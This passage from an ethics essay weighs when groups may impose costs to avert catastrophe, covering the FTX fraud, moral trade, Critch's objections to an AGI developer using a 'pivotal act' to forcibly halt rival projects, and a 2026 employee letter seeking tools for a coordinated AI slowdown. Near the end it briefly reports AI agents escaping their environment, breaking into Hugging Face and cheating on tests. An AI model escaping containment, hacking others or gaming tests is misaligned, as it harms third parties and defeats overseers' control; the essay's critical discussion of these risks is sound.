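It is harder to tell how far moral reasoning led him to do this. Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules against lying and stealing didn't fit that view. She also said he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world if the other outcome made the world more than twice as good. She had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account of the coin toss is consistent with an interview before the collapse, in which he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would take a similar gamble. But when the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him just after the collapse whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, he replied that a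 lot of it had been.

The trial therefore established the fraud much more firmly than the motive. Bankman-Fried's philosophy may have helped him justify using the deposits, but he also had ordinary selfish reasons to keep his trading firm from failing. Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect this mixture of motives, and Bankman-Fried may not have known which was stronger.

The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their deposits at the time of the collapse, with interest. That doesn't excuse what he did. The judge compared him to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and pays back his victim. The customers never agreed to the bet, and while they waited for repayment they missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices.

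On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, a member of the EA Forum posted a statement that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable, and linked to Yudkowsky's essay, which was then fourteen years old. The rule was well known, but it had done little good while it relied on the person it was meant to restrain to follow it. Independent directors and a separate account for deposits would have protected customers better.

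### Moral trade

People who accept these reasons for restraint can still pursue unusual aims by bargaining. Ord defines *moral trade* as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter. Victoria cares a great deal about animals and gives only about $100 a year to the poor. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

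Opponents can trade too. Suppose a safety group plans to spend $1 million campaigning for a ban on the medical technology, and a patients' group plans to spend the same amount opposing the ban. If the campaigns are equally effective, they will cancel out. The two groups could instead each give their $1 million to a network that detects new pathogens. This would lower the risk of catastrophe, as the safety group wants, and give some protection to the patients, who are especially vulnerable to infection.

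The bargain can still work if the groups are somewhat overconfident, by a calculation that follows Ord's. If each group thinks its own campaign is twice as effective as its opponent's, it will consider the present plan worth the same as $500,000 of unopposed campaigning for its side. It should still prefer that $2 million go to the network, provided that a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in its own campaign.

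In the medical case, the group could only withhold the technology or let it go ahead. Without that restriction, both sides may be able to get most of what they want. The patients would get the technology, and spending on preventing catastrophes would offset the added risk to humanity. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate, $400 billion lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by one in a thousand. If a thousandth of the money had a thousandth of the effect, $400 million would offset a one-in-a-million risk, at a cost of $400 per patient. Not all of those catastrophes would lead to extinction. If one in ten did, the cost would be $4,000 per patient, still far below the $700,000 at which cost-benefit analysis values a 10% chance of survival.

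Such bargains are hard to arrange because each side has to trust that the other will keep its promise and would not have done the same thing anyway. If the government was already going to pay for the defences, the safety group gains nothing by agreeing to the release. A deposit that a party forfeits if it breaks the agreement can help each side trust the other's promise, but there is no comparable way to show what a party would have done without the agreement.

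Consequentialists are harder to trust than people who think promises bind them whatever the results. Ord notes that, under most forms of consequentialism, they should break a bargain if there is no enforcement and they have no reputation to lose. Shulman and Thornley's commitment is hard to believe for the same reason.

A bargain guarantees an improvement only by the standards of those who make it. Two groups could agree on a policy that a third group thinks is terrible, and future people can't bargain at all. Payments can also create bad incentives. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A laboratory could begin dangerous research for the same reason.

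### Whether a small group should end a risk by force

Bargaining may seem hopeless when a rival's next project could kill everyone. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) describes an argument he had heard from dozens of people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers are extremely careful, and that if the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. They concluded that the first group should use its own system to shut down all the others by force. Supporters call such a single decisive step a *pivotal act*.

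Critch broadly accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because a group with such a powerful system would not have to act alone. Well before it had AGI, the group would probably have developed other surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology. Critch would also change the second premise to say that the *world* lets the other projects continue, which makes stopping them the world's problem and not only the leading developer's.

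He thinks even planning such a step does harm. Other organisations would be reluctant to work with the group. As it grew, its members would come to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before their rivals could respond. Rivals who heard about the plan from former employees would fear for their own safety, hurry, and take more risks, which could bring about the reckless race the plan was meant to end.

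Critch agrees that humanity should have some way to shut down an out-of-control AI system, but he objects to AI developers planning to do this themselves. In a later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through a series of smaller actions. This would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

Some readers replied that he had misunderstood the disagreement. They said that people who favour a single drastic step are mostly pessimistic about persuading governments, and that "humanity should do it" is not a plan for someone governments won't listen to. This is a fair reply to his charge of bad logic, but it doesn't address his point about how such a plan affects everyone else's behaviour. Another reader asked why the leading group couldn't use its advantage to help people defend themselves, which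 would threaten nobody. If that would work, the argument for force fails even if governments never listen.

### People who create the danger didn't ask either

The best reply to the case for restraint is that it can be one-sided. A company that builds a technology it thinks might kill everyone hasn't asked for anyone's consent. If people who want to prevent catastrophes wait for permission anyway, the reckless will decide what happens. Doing nothing is therefore not a neutral way of respecting people's preferences.

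This reply justifies some measures much better than others. Someone who endangers everybody without their agreement has little right to complain when others stop her, so governments may reasonably restrict her work or make her pay for safety measures. Her employees may be right to warn the public. But the patients in the medical case haven't endangered anyone, and another team's recklessness doesn't weaken their claim to treatment. The reply is also easy to abuse, because each side in a race can call itself responsible and its rival the threat. For example, AI companies that refuse to slow down often say that less careful competitors would overtake them.

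If a race between two companies is a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. But extinction would also kill the winner, so a company that thinks its own participation makes catastrophe much more likely may have reason to slow down alone. It has less reason if it thinks others would take the same risk anyway, and it then needs a way for everyone to slow down together.

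### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By 4 August it had more than 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), in which the congressman endorsed the letter.

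The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signatories warn that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools a coordinated slowdown would require, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

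The signatories asked for a collective decision, though some could have tried to force the issue themselves, for example by disrupting their employers' work. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, argued that democratic processes should set the pace of AI and that companies must first disclose more, since the public can't decide without information.

The letter's modest wording let people with very different fears sign it. Someone who thinks a slowdown is urgent and someone who doubts that it will ever be necessary can both want the option of one. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares, who leads an AI safety institute, told Mowshowitz's readers that it was soft-pedalling. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language,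 but thought that it would have kept important people from signing.

The letter is a much better model than secret action, but it doesn't amount to public consent. By one count, the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and most of the world has no vote in American elections. The signatories also still work for companies that create the risk. Those companies could benefit from an agreement that protected them from new competitors, so outsiders should have a say in its terms. Some elected lawmakers are also worried. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) says recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies should be "a warning shot to us all".

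*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports a growing view in the industry that no company can risk slowing down alone. The US Treasury made a similar argument about countries, objecting to a pause because China wouldn't pause, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). But the same article reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Some restraint is evidently possible without an agreement, though it may not last if rivals keep going.

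The letter also shows that senior people at competing companies will publicly ask for limits on their own industry, which should make the pessimists in Critch's dispute with his readers somewhat less pessimistic. But governments may still fail to agree on those limits in time.

### Four questions before imposing a cost

The reasons for restraint suggest four questions to ask before making other people worse off to prevent a catastrophe. The table applies them to several cases.

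| Measure | Would those affected accept it on their own values? | Can anyone undo it? | Has anyone asked them? | Is there a cooperative route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tax pays for a network that detects new pathogens | Most would, since it protects them too | Yes | Yes, through elections | This is one |
| The inventors keep quiet | The patients would not | Partly, but not for patients who die first | No | Consult a regulator, or pay for defences that offset the risk |
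| The saboteurs destroy another team's work | The patients would not | Partly, but not for patients who die first | No | Warn the team or the regulator |
| One AI developer forcibly stops the rest | Its rivals would not, and others would disagree | Probably not | No | Show outsiders the danger and support regulation |
| Governments prepare tools for slowing AI | Many would, though some would fear a long delay | Yes, before anyone uses them | Partly, through governments | This is one |

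The question about values concerns people's actual values, so the saboteurs can't satisfy it by arguing that the patients would agree if they were longtermists. Some refusals also carry more weight than others. A patient who would lose her treatment has a much stronger claim than a company that would lose the profits from endangering her.

If the danger is too urgent for officials to ask people in advance, other safeguards can become more important. Officials should choose a step that they can reverse, disclose it as soon as possible, and let somebody else decide whether it continues. For example, the inventors could hold the technology back for three months and take their evidence in confidence to a medicines regulator, with experts on engineered pathogens and representatives of the patients present. The inventors would then no longer be making the decision alone. Some patients would still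 die because of the delay, so the inventors would need good grounds for thinking that the review could change the decision.
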